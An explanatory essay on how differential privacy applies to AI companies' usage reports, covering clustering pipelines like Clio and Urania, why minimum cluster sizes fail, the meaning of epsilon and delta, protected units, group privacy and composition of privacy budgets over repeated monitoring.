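# Differential privacy in reports on AI usage, and what it lets them say about rare dangerous conversations

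## How AI usage reports are made and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) lists the US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that have adopted it.

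Such a limit is useful to companies that run AI assistants. They hold huge numbers of private conversations, and several publish usage reports, which contain counts, shares or topic descriptions computed from what users typed. A report can describe the population accurately and still expose someone in it. The risk is greatest for rare topics, including some that outsiders have most reason to ask about, such as requests for help with a weapon.

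Product teams want the reports because they otherwise know little about what people do with a general-purpose assistant. Safety teams want them because tests written before release cover only the harms their authors imagined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built partly for that reason. Shortly after launching a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, the company ran the tool on a large sample of conversations that used the feature, to look for misuse it had not foreseen.

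When Anthropic (2026) opened the same tool to three outside groups, it acknowledged that researchers outside the companies had lacked good options. They could rely on company analyses, which tend to cover what the company wants to know, or study public collections of chats, which lean towards casual use. Economists, policymakers and the public want to know which jobs and parts of daily life AI has reached. OpenAI published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 with that aim.

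AI companies have models read the conversations for these reports because human reviewers can't do it. Users send millions of messages a day, many of them sensitive, and some would distress a reviewer.

### From conversations to clusters

The tool that Tamkin and colleagues describe, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, follows the usual pipeline. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version, which has the same outline.

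1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, for instance what task the user wants done. The prompt tells the model to leave out names and other identifying details. In one public example a user asks, in shaky English, how to solve "gpu consume" while fine-tuning a model. The summary records a request for guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.
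2. A smaller model converts each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, even when they share few words.
3. A clustering algorithm called k-means groups the vectors. It starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. The analyst picks k, which can run to many thousands.
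4. The pipeline drops every cluster that falls below a minimum size. Clio sets minimums for both accounts and conversations, and Google discards any cluster with fewer than 10 unique users.
5. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster, along with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. The GPU question ended up under a heading about technical guidance on developing language models. In Clio another model then checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

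Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, nearly all of it for the first step. At that price a company can repeat the run as often as it likes, but each repetition adds to the total privacy loss.

This process produces discovered clusters, which no one named beforehand. A company can instead use fixed categories, which are topics it writes down before looking at the data. OpenAI's study used classifiers to sort conversations into such categories. The label of a fixed category would exist even if no user had ever raised the topic, so only the count can disclose information about users. With a discovered cluster, the label can also disclose information, because it exists only as a result of certain people's conversations.

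### Why a minimum cluster size is not a guarantee

Whether a minimum group size hides a person depends on what the reader of the report already knows, even though someone in a group of 50 seems well hidden.

Suppose that, to hide small groups, a report includes only clusters with at least 50 users, and that one cluster is about coping at work with a very rare illness. Only 50 of the assistant's users have the illness, and 49 of them have said on a patients' forum that they ask the assistant about it. The cluster will appear in the next report if the remaining person also asked and will be left out otherwise, so anyone who follows the forum can use the report to find out whether that person did.

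The observer can do this without a forum. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack in which the adversary plants one conversation fewer than the minimum, so that the cluster survives only if the target's conversation joins it. A higher minimum makes this more work, since the attacker has to know or fake 999 members instead of 49, but the inference is the same. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that planting conversations is impractical, because outsiders learn the sampling window only after a study and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling. That may well be true of most attackers, but it is a judgement about what attackers will bother to do, and it can go out of date.

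Subtracting one count from another also gets around minimum sizes. Imagine a report that lists 4,000 users who asked about inheritance tax and 3,999 who asked about it from outside Liechtenstein. Both numbers are above any reasonable threshold, but together they reveal that exactly one user in Liechtenstein asked. Karmitsa and colleagues trace this family of problems to the "tracker attack" of 1979, in which carefully chosen queries got around a database's suppression rules. Anthropic gives an example from its own tool. If a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the suppressed remainder is a single conversation with high frustration. The company counts this as a privacy harm only when it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

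### The definition

In each of these cases, the observer tries to tell from the published report whether a certain person's data was used to produce it. Differential privacy limits how well any observer can do this.

Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one protected unit added or removed. The two are then neighbouring datasets. The protected unit is whatever the guarantee treats as a single contribution: one conversation, say, or everything that one user did in a week. Let M be a randomized computation that takes a dataset and produces the report. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

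Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from M's random choices. The definition assumes nothing about what the observer knows, so the inequality must hold even for an observer who knows every record in the dataset except one, like the person reading the forum.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much including or excluding one person's data can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0, the probabilities can't change at all, which makes the report useless, because removing everyone from the dataset one at a time would leave them the same. At ε = 0.1, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of up to about 1.11. The limit rises to 2.72 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

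Delta allows a small amount of failure on top of that. It needs to be very small, because a program that published each user's conversations in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. With 100 million users and δ = 0.00001, that program would expose about a thousand people.

The minimum-size rule fails this test. The probability that the cluster appears is 0 with 49 members and 1 with 50, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this requires δ = 1, which gives no protection. Any rule without randomness fails in the same way unless it ignores its data entirely, because adding one person to some dataset will change the output and reveal that person's presence. Differentially private reports therefore have to contain noise.

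The inequality also doesn't specify the unit being protected, so two systems with the same ε can offer very different protection. If someone has forty conversations about an illness in a week, a guarantee for single conversations protects them much less than one that covers the whole week, because the forty together affect the report far more than any one of them.

### Noise on a count

The simplest private computation is a count with Laplace noise. It needs a contribution bound, a cap on how much one protected unit can add to the count. Call the cap Δ. The company computes the true count and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which sets how wide the curve is, equals the contribution bound divided by epsilon:

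b = Δ / ε

The distribution of the published number has the same peaked shape in both worlds, centred on the true count in each. Adding or removing one protected unit shifts the curve by at most Δ. The curve's height at distance x from its centre is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so a shift of Δ changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε. The inequality therefore holds with δ = 0.

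A count over a hundred million people needs no more noise than a count over a hundred, so large companies can publish private totals with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise depends on how much the rules allow any one user to add. If one account can add 3,000 conversations to a total, the noise has to be large enough to hide all 3,000, so in practice the company sets a low cap and discards whatever exceeds it. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research design for private summaries of chatbot use, applies the same idea to text by letting each conversation contribute at most five keywords to the description of its cluster.

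Once a result is differentially private, it stays so whatever anyone does with it afterwards, provided they do not go back to the raw data. This property, called post-processing, lets a company round the noisy counts, turn them into percentages, or have a language model write them up. Adding noise to the counts of an ordinary pipeline would not make that pipeline differentially private, because the model that writes the description in step 5 reads summaries of actual conversations, and noise on the counts does not protect that text. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model only keywords that have already passed through a noisy tally, so its description counts as post-processing.

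### Who sees the raw data

In the usual arrangement, a trusted party holds the raw data, computes the true count and then adds noise. For an AI usage report, that party is the company itself, which holds the conversations. In other designs, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, but when an assistant runs on the company's servers, the company has already received the text.

The guarantee covers only the released output, not what the company's own systems or staff can see. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that theirs applies only to the final set of summaries. It does not cover an employee with access to the logs or a thief who copies them. Safety work often depends on staff having that access. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic runs Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised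 staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. A company could do all of this and still publish a differentially private report.

### Twenty users among 100 million

To see how the definition affects a rare and dangerous topic, suppose an assistant has 100 million weekly users who hold 500 million conversations a week, and 20 of those users seek help with a biological weapon. That is one user in five million. The assumed number of users is plausible, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its 2025 study.

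This example assumes that the company named this category in advance and that its classifier makes no mistakes. The protected unit is everything a user did that week. Each user counts once, however many conversations they had, so the contribution bound is 1. At ε = 1, the company publishes 20 plus one random draw from a Laplace distribution with scale 1.

That draw is usually small. The chance that it exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t), so the published number lands between 17 and 23 about 95% of the time. A typical release might be 21.3, which the company can round to 21. A reader who knows who 19 of the users are still cannot tell whether a particular suspect is the twentieth, because the published figure is at most 2.72 times as likely in one case as in the other. But the reader can be quite sure that the group exists. If nobody had asked about biological weapons, the noise alone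 would produce a figure of 10 or more in only about one in 44,000 releases.

Counting conversations instead of users makes the result less accurate. Suppose each of the 20 users had five conversations on the subject, for a true total of 100, and the company caps every user at 100 conversations. The noise now has scale 100, and the margin that covers 95% of releases is 300 in either direction, three times the true total.

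The good result for the user count also depends on processing every conversation, but published studies generally use samples. A random sample of one million of the 500 million conversations would contain, on average, 0.2 of the hundred dangerous ones, and about 82% of such samples would contain none. The topic would be missing from reports based on those samples even before any privacy rule was applied.

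The company also has to have thought of the category beforehand. If it has to find the cluster in the data instead, the appearance of a title about biological weapons reveals that somebody asked about them, no matter how much noise the company adds to the count.

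## Theory: what epsilon stops an observer from learning about one user

The definition of differential privacy compares how probable a usage report is with and without one person's data. Someone reading the report may instead want to know how probable it is that a particular person's data went into it. The reader can work this out from the comparison using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

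### A limit on the odds

Suppose an observer wonders whether Anna's conversations are in the data behind a report on a rare illness. Before reading it, the observer puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. By Bayes' rule, the report changes those odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × Pr[report | Anna in the data] / Pr[report | Anna not in the data]

When δ is zero, differential privacy caps that fraction at e^ε, whatever the report contains, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. They can't shrink by more than that factor either, because the definition applies in both directions. A report with a small ε therefore can't do much to reduce an observer's suspicion of Anna.

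At ε = 1, the observer's odds can rise from 1/999 (a probability of 0.1%) to at most 2.72/999 (about 0.27%). The maximum probability is 13% at ε = 5 and 99.8% at ε = 13. It also depends heavily on what the observer believed beforehand.

| ε | Odds grow by a factor of at most | Ceiling from 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling from 1% | Ceiling from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
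| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% | 2.67% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% | 60% | 99.3% |
| 13 | 442,413 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.9998% |

Someone who picked a name at random from the 100 million users in the earlier example would start with a 1 in 5 million chance of being right, and even ε = 13 would raise that to only 8%. But the people most likely to use a report against Anna, such as an employer or a former husband, would probably already suspect her. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) add in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that ε limits only how far a belief can move. Whether a move from 1% to 2.67% matters depends on what is at stake.

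These ceilings compare a dataset that includes Anna's data with one that doesn't. If an observer already knows that she uses the assistant and wants to learn only what she asked, the comparison is between two versions of her data. Changing one version to the other means removing one and adding the other, so the limit can double to 2ε. At ε = 1, a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 could then rise to 0.73%.

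### What delta adds

With δ above zero, some reports can exceed the e^ε limit. In the extreme case, only Anna's data could have produced the report, for instance because a cluster title repeats a phrase only she used. An observer who sees that report can be certain her data was included. The report has probability zero without her data, so by the inequality, its probability with her data is at most δ.

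*Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) uses probabilistic differential privacy, a stricter definition than the ordinary one, under which δ is exactly the probability that the e^ε limit fails. Under the ordinary definition, small violations can be somewhat more likely than δ, but large ones stay rare. At ε = 1, the reports that multiply the odds by more than e², or 7.4, have a combined probability of at most 1.6δ.

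Some variants of differential privacy rule out a total failure of privacy. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend these variants over the (ε, δ) version where possible, but note that they can't take a set of categories from the data itself. A report that names clusters discovered in the data therefore has to accept some δ.

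### The same limit as a test

An observer can also use the report in a statistical test, with a rule chosen in advance such as "if the published count is above 19.5, conclude that Anna is in the data". The rule's false-positive rate is how often it leads to that conclusion when she isn't in the data, and its true-positive rate is how often it does so when she is.

Let S be the set of reports that lead the observer to accuse her. The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], where D contains her data, and the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], where D′ does not. Putting both into the definition gives

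true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved this for δ = 0. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give the version with δ, together with a second limit that comes from swapping the datasets and looking at the reports that lead to no accusation:

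true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ)

If an observer tolerates a false-positive rate of 1% and we ignore δ, then at ε = 1 the test catches Anna at most 2.7% of the time, little better than the 1% from accusing people at random. At ε = 5, the first formula gives an upper bound of 148%, which is no limit, and the second gives 99.3%.

A test that good is consistent with the 13% ceiling for the same ε, as an old survey technique called randomized response shows. Suppose a company publishes a list of a million named users, 1,000 of whom asked about the illness, with a yes or no beside each name for whether that user asked. Before publishing, it flips each answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The list is differentially private with parameter ε if a user with no data counts as a no.

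At ε = 5, the company flips 0.67% of the answers. The list marks yes for about 993 of the 1,000 people who asked and about 6,700 who didn't, so a person marked yes has a 13% chance of having asked. At ε = 13, the company flips about two answers in the entire list. The list would still be differentially private, though a company is unlikely to publish it.

### One person with a secret and a million with recipes

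The definition has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so the limit is e^ε whether a pair includes a million people who asked about recipes or a single person who asked about something shameful.

When a company adds Laplace noise to a count of users at ε = 1, adding one person changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most 2.72, whether the true count goes from 999,999 to 1,000,000 or from 0 to 1. Wasserman and Zhou stress that the definition of differential privacy has to use ratios of probabilities because ratios protect rare cases. If the rule instead capped the difference between the probabilities at 0.01, a company could name the only member of a cluster in one report out of a hundred.

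The same e^ε limit applies to the lone member of a tiny cluster as to everyone else, without any extra noise. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist, seemed to suggest otherwise when he said in NIST's announcement of its final guidelines that small groups tend to stand out and so may need more noise. That advice is sensible for hiding the group as a whole, or when ε is so large that the limit allows almost anything, but the limit on one member doesn't require it. The noise is much larger in proportion to a small count, though, which restricts how small a cluster the report can show.

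The same limit can still allow very different amounts of harm. Raising a neighbour's belief that someone asked about lasagne from 50% to 73% does no harm, but if the belief is that they asked for help with an illegal sexual interest, the same increase could lead to them losing a job or a marriage.

### One conversation or everything a user did

So far we have assumed that the protected unit covers all of Anna's data. Urania, the Google Research design, has a narrower guarantee, which Liu and colleagues prove for datasets that differ by a single conversation.

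Suppose Anna had 40 conversations about her illness and the company reports ε = 1 per conversation. Removing Anna from the data means removing all 40 conversations, and each removal can change the probability of a given report by up to a factor of e. Her guarantee is therefore only ε = 40. An observer's odds that she is in the data could grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^17, so the guarantee is useless to her in practice.

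This bound is close to what an observer can actually learn. If the company publishes a count of conversations about the illness, with noise of scale 1, and the observer knows other people had 200 of them, Anna's 40 bring the published figure to near 240. The noise would have to shift the count by 20 or more to leave the observer unsure, and the chance of that is about two in a billion.

Near and Darais consider the protected unit in many ways more important to real privacy than ε. They suggest checking a unit by writing down two situations that an adversary would like to tell apart. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, and one customer buys 610 of them. Protection for single purchases hides whether that customer bought one more or one fewer, but is not guaranteed to hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. For an AI assistant, the two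 situations might be "Anna asked about the illness once, perhaps for a friend" and "Anna asks about it every other day". These situations produce neighbouring datasets only if the unit covers everything Anna did.

Units that cover a period of time fall in between. Near and Darais note that a limit on what a user can contribute per month protects what the user did in a single month, but not something the user does every month. This matters for people with a chronic illness and for anyone who works on a dangerous project over a long period.

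A company can get user-level protection by capping each user's total contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) does this for topics fixed in advance. The system gives each conversation a total weight of at most 1, divided among the topics it touches. If a user's weights add up to more than a limit B, the system scales them all down so that they total B. With B = 2, Anna's 40 conversations count as two. She gets the same guarantee as someone who used the assistant twice, but the company's totals under-represent heavy users.

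Razeghi points out that Urania can't protect all of a user's conversations together by adjusting one number, because a user with many conversations affects both the private clustering step and the statistics for several clusters. The company would have to limit the user's influence at each stage and add up the privacy loss across stages. Even then, "user" usually means an account, so someone with three accounts would count as three users.

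### Small groups that outsiders can recognize

The argument about Anna's 40 conversations also applies to groups of people. If the guarantee protects each user at ε, it protects a group of k users at kε. With ε = 1 per user, a family of four gets ε = 4, or a factor of 55, and a group of twenty gets ε = 20, or a factor of 485 million.

Delta gets worse as well. For a group of k it grows to

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

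so with ε = 1 and δ at one in a billion, the slack for a group of 20 is about 0.28. A guarantee that might fail for one person in a billion allows more than a one-in-four chance of complete failure for the group.

This may not matter much for a scattered group. In the earlier example, differential privacy hid each of the 20 users who sought help with a biological weapon, but the published count still revealed that the group existed, which is what a safety researcher wants to learn from the report.

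Outsiders can learn about individual members when they can recognize the group. Suppose the police know of one sect whose 20 members do everything together, and the published count is 21. If the true count is either 20, all from the sect, or zero, the published figure is e^20 times as probable if the members asked as if they didn't. The police can conclude that every member asked. Yet removing any one member's data would have changed the probability of that figure by a factor of at most 2.72, so the company has kept its promise to each of them.

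The odds limit does not rule this out, because its derivation assumes that Anna's presence in the data reveals nothing about who else is in it. If she belongs to the sect and is in the data, the other 19 probably are too, and their data moves the observer's odds along with hers. Brännvall and colleagues give families as an example of such correlated data.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith avoid this problem in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) by comparing what the observer believes after seeing the actual report with what the same observer would have believed if the company had left out Anna's data. For small ε, the two beliefs are close, whatever the observer knew beforehand. In the sect's case, they are close because the police would have reached the same conclusion about Anna from the data on the other 19.

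### Harm to people who were never in the data

By the same reasoning, a report can hurt someone whose data the company never had. A usage report might find, correctly, that most users from one small law school have the assistant write their graded essays. An employer who reads it might then turn down a graduate who has never opened an account. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, and neither would opting out, because the finding would be the same without any one student's data.

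Near and Darais describe an older, stricter definition of disclosure, which goes back to Tore Dalenius. Under it, a disclosure occurs whenever statistics let someone infer something about a person more confidently. Later work showed that preventing all such inferences is generally impossible if anyone is to learn anything from the statistics. The definition that replaced it requires only that an observer learn nothing about a person that they couldn't have learned without that person's data. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, from July 2026, are similar in that they accept inferences from the population at large, as Brännvall and colleagues report.

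Differential privacy limits what a usage report reveals about any one user, but when a report does harm, it often harms a group. A company has to judge for itself whether publishing a finding about a small school or a minority language will hurt people. Lowering ε prevents that harm only if it adds enough noise to hide the finding.

The guarantee also doesn't cover other releases from the same data. Near and Darais warn that if a company publishes differentially private counts alongside a few real example prompts, the privacy of the counts doesn't protect the people who wrote the prompts. The US Census Bureau deliberately made a comparable mix of releases from the 2020 census. It published a few kinds of figures exactly, including state population totals and the number of housing units in each block, and added noise to other counts.

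The privacy guarantee also doesn't ensure that a report is accurate. A language model that summarizes differentially private counts can reverse a comparison or mention a topic that isn't in them, and the summary is still differentially private. Razeghi handles this separately, with a program that checks each concept and number in the text against the released figures.

### The dispute over large epsilon

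Many companies and agencies have used values of ε close to 13 or higher, even though ε = 13 can let an observer become nearly certain about a user. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia, 2021) argues that when organisations release whole datasets or train models, they usually get acceptable accuracy only at values of ε so large that the guarantee is meaningless. An organisation can then claim to use differential privacy while giving people little of the protection it is meant to provide.

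*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) accepts that an ε close to zero guarantees privacy, but doubts that any other value can be given a clear privacy meaning. It also expects two datasets released with the same ε to differ in how vulnerable they are.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, worked with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan on *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019). They interviewed practitioners and found no consensus on how to choose epsilon. They proposed a public registry where organisations would record their epsilon values and how they chose them. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a label with similar information, which would also give δ, the protected unit and how useful the results are.

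Publishing ε alone can mislead in either direction. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10^−20. An organisation can therefore report a small ε by choosing a large δ, and readers who look only at ε would miss this.

Defenders of larger values reply that ε describes a worst case and that realistic attackers do far less damage. Their best example is the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61. That value by itself would allow an attack to succeed nearly every time. But the bureau had tracked its noise with another variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, and Terada and colleagues show that much of the reported ε comes from the conversion. The bureau converted the budgets for people and housing separately, at δ = 10^−10, and added the results, 17.14 and 2.47. Combining the budgets before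 converting would have given 17.44.

Terada and colleagues then calculated what value of ε, with δ = 0, would limit an attacker as tightly as the original guarantee does. They found about 4.25 for an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 2.94 for one who accepts 5%. Both values are much better than 19.61 but still not very strict, since the formula above allows true-positive rates of about 70% and 95%, respectively.

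Experiments on trained models also support the defence. Brännvall and colleagues cite work in which attacks came close to the theoretical limit only when the attacker could choose the whole dataset and alter the training steps. Attackers without those powers did much worse.

How far this applies to usage reports depends on what the observer already knows about the cluster. At ε = 13, the noise on a count of users has a scale of 0.08, so rounding the published figure gives the exact count 99.8% of the time. That is harmless for a cluster about recipes, because an observer whose estimate of how many other people asked is off by thousands can't tell whether one more did. But an observer of a cluster about a rare illness may know every other member from a patients' forum, which is the knowledge the worst case assumes. An attacker who planted most of a cluster, as in *CLIOPATRA*, has the same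 knowledge because they wrote the other conversations.

The argument for accepting a large ε is therefore weakest for small, identifiable clusters. A company that tests its report on typical users and finds little leakage still doesn't know much about how much the report leaks about people in those clusters.

### How to judge a company's claim

NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). They are for anyone who has to evaluate a claim of differential privacy, such as a vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

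NIST's guidelines set no legal limit on ε. According to Brännvall and colleagues' summary of the final text, they offer loose starting points: 0.1 generally gives strong protection, values below 1 are reasonable, and values towards the upper end of the 1 to 20 range used in many deployments don't always protect people in practice. NIST encourages organisations to evaluate the risk of the actual release as well, especially when ε is above 1.

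The 2023 draft arranges the things to check as a pyramid. Epsilon is at the top, and the protected unit is just below it. The lower layers include the correctness of the algorithm, the security of the system and how the organisation collects its data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a small epsilon gives little protection if the software has a bug or somebody steals the logs. Near and Darais recommend user-level protection as the default and advise against comparing the epsilons of two systems that protect different units.

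If a company announces "ε = 1" for its usage report, readers also need to know δ, whether the unit of protection is a conversation or a user, and what period the guarantee covers. If the company used another variant of differential privacy and converted the result, it should also publish the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion. These details don't establish how small ε has to be, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

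## Theory: how the privacy budget adds up over repeated monitoring queries

An observer who learns almost nothing about Anna from one usage report can learn a lot about her from a year of reports. Companies that watch for misuse count the same topics every week, and the users are mostly the same people.

In the rare-illness example, Anna may be the fiftieth member of the cluster, and the observer knows that the other 49 ask about the illness every week. Each week the company publishes the number of users in the cluster with Laplace noise of scale 1, so each report has ε = 1. After one report, the observer's best guess about Anna is wrong 30% of the time. After a year, the observer can subtract 49 from each weekly figure and add up the results. The total should be near 52 if Anna asked every week and near 0 if she never did. The noise in the 52 figures partly cancels, leaving the total with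 a standard deviation of about 10, so the guess is now wrong less than 1% of the time.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that learns something about a new employee because the number of employees receiving prenatal care goes up on the day she starts.

Monitoring queries are also hard to predict. An analyst who sees a rise in user questions about pesticides will want to know which pesticides, and then which countries the questions came from. Composition rules, which add up the privacy loss from several releases, therefore have to cover queries that depend on earlier answers.

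### Adding up epsilon

The simplest rule is basic composition. If k releases draw on the same people's data, the whole series is differentially private with

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k  and  δ_total = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

The proof is short when every δ is zero. The company draws fresh noise for each release, so the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities. Anna's data can change each probability by a factor of at most e to the power of that release's ε, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e to the power of the sum of the ε values. The rule still holds when an analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.

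Because the ε values add up, 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 52 for the year. That would let an observer's odds about any one user grow by a factor of up to 4 × 10^22, which is effectively no limit. To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the company can use only ε = 1/52 for each report. The Laplace noise on each weekly count then has scale 52, or a standard deviation of about 74, and the published figure lands within 156 of the truth 95% of the time. This noise is too large to reliably detect the 20 users who sought help with a biological weapon.

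The company could instead publish one figure in December, the number of users who had asked at least once that year. The whole budget would go to that figure, so its noise would have scale 1. The group would be clearly visible in the figure, but only up to a year after its members had asked.

The total includes every release about Anna, whoever makes it. A company's product team and safety team draw on the same budget if they both release statistics. Steinke points out that organisations holding data on the same people don't need to coordinate, because the combination of their private releases is still private. But the epsilons add up, and if Anna uses three companies' assistants, none of the companies knows her total.

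### Groups that don't overlap

The sum is too pessimistic when each release covers different people. If every user belongs to exactly one country, a company can publish a count for each of 200 countries at ε = 1, and the whole table still has ε = 1. Removing Anna changes only her own country's count. This rule is called parallel composition, and the total is the largest of the separate epsilons:

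ε_total = max(ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_k)

The privacy proof for Google's Urania uses both rules. The system uses a privacy budget of ε_c to find the cluster centres, ε_size to estimate how large the clusters are and ε_hist to choose keywords for them. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so Liu and colleagues count ε_hist once, even if the system tallies keywords for thousands of clusters. The three stages all use the same conversations, so their budgets add up to ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist.

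Since Urania protects only single conversations, the keyword stage can cost a user with conversations in ten clusters up to 10 × ε_hist.

Weekly reports overlap because users return. A company could prevent this by splitting its users at random into 52 panels and reading only one panel's conversations each week. Each user would then contribute to one report a year, and the total privacy loss for the year would be ε = 1. But to estimate the total for all users, the company has to multiply each panel's count by 52, which also multiplies the noise. The noise is then at scale 52 again, and the estimate also has sampling error. In about two weeks out of three, the panel would contain none of the 20 users.

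### Why many small releases cost less than their sum

Steinke shows that no bound can improve on basic composition while δ stays at zero. If the company publishes 52 weekly counts with Laplace noise and every figure comes out above the true count, the evidence that Anna is in the data reaches the full limit set by basic composition. The chance of all 52 noise draws being positive is one in 4.5 quadrillion. Usually some weeks' figures are evidence that Anna is in the data and others are evidence that she isn't, so they partly cancel out.

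Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this fact in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. In the version that Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) give in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, k releases with the same ε and δ have a total of

ε_total = ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))  and  δ_total = kδ + δ′

The first term limits the average evidence that the releases provide. For small ε it is close to ε²k, much less than the εk of basic composition. The second term allows for the evidence to exceed that average by chance, and it grows only with the square root of k. The company chooses δ′, which allows for the small chance that the evidence exceeds the sum of the two terms.

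With 52 reports at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^−6, the two terms are 0.55 and 3.79. The total privacy loss for the year is about 4.3, a modest improvement on the 5.2 that basic composition gives. At ε = 1 the terms are 89 and 38, and their total of 127 is far worse than the 52 from basic composition. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove a result that reduces the first term to kε²/2. This lowers the total to 4.05 at ε = 0.1 and 64 at ε = 1, where basic composition still gives the smaller bound. All of these bounds are valid, so the company can use the smallest.

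The theorem is meant for releases that each reveal little. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it only for k releases with k below 1/ε², which at ε = 1 excludes even a single release. With δ′ = 10^−6, the tighter formula also can't improve on basic composition for fewer than 28 releases, however small ε is. The improvement is large when a company makes many releases, each with a small ε. For 8,760 hourly reports at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 87.6 and the tighter formula gives about 5.4.

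At ε = 1 per week, the typical privacy loss over a year is lower than 52 but still far too high. If Anna asks every week and the observer knows everyone else in the cluster, the evidence from a typical year multiplies the observer's odds by about 200 million. At ε = 0.1 per week, it multiplies them by about 1.3.

### Gaussian noise and concentrated accounting

Bun and Steinke also define zero-concentrated differential privacy, the variant that the Census Bureau used to track its noise in 2020. It measures the cost of a release with a parameter called rho (ρ), and it works especially well with Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the contribution bound, a count costs

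ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

The company adds up the ρ of every release and converts the total to ordinary differential privacy once, at the end:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The privacy loss ρ from each count is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, so publishing 52 weekly counts under the same total ρ requires only √52, or about 7.2, times as much noise on each count as publishing one. For a yearly ε of 1 with δ = 10^−6, the company can use a total ρ of about 0.0175. Each weekly count gets 1/52 of that, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 39.

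The conversion formula leads to slightly more noise than necessary. Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian noise lowers the standard deviation to about 30. The table shows how much noise each method requires for 52 weekly counts if the whole year has to stay at ε = 1 and each user adds at most 1 to each count.

| Method | δ for the year | Standard deviation of the noise | Margin that covers 95% of counts |
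|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, Laplace noise | 0 | 74 | ±156 |
| Advanced composition (tighter form), Laplace noise | 10^−6 | 55 | ±116 |
| Concentrated accounting, Gaussian noise | 10^−6 | 39 | ±76 |
| Exact formula, Gaussian noise | 10^−6 | 30 | ±60 |

Better accounting cuts the margin by more than half, but a weekly count of 20 still can't be distinguished from noise. If the same 20 people asked every week, the average of the 52 counts in the third row would have noise with a standard deviation of about 5, and the group could be distinguished from zero. By spreading the budget over the year, the company loses the ability to see a change from one week to the next.

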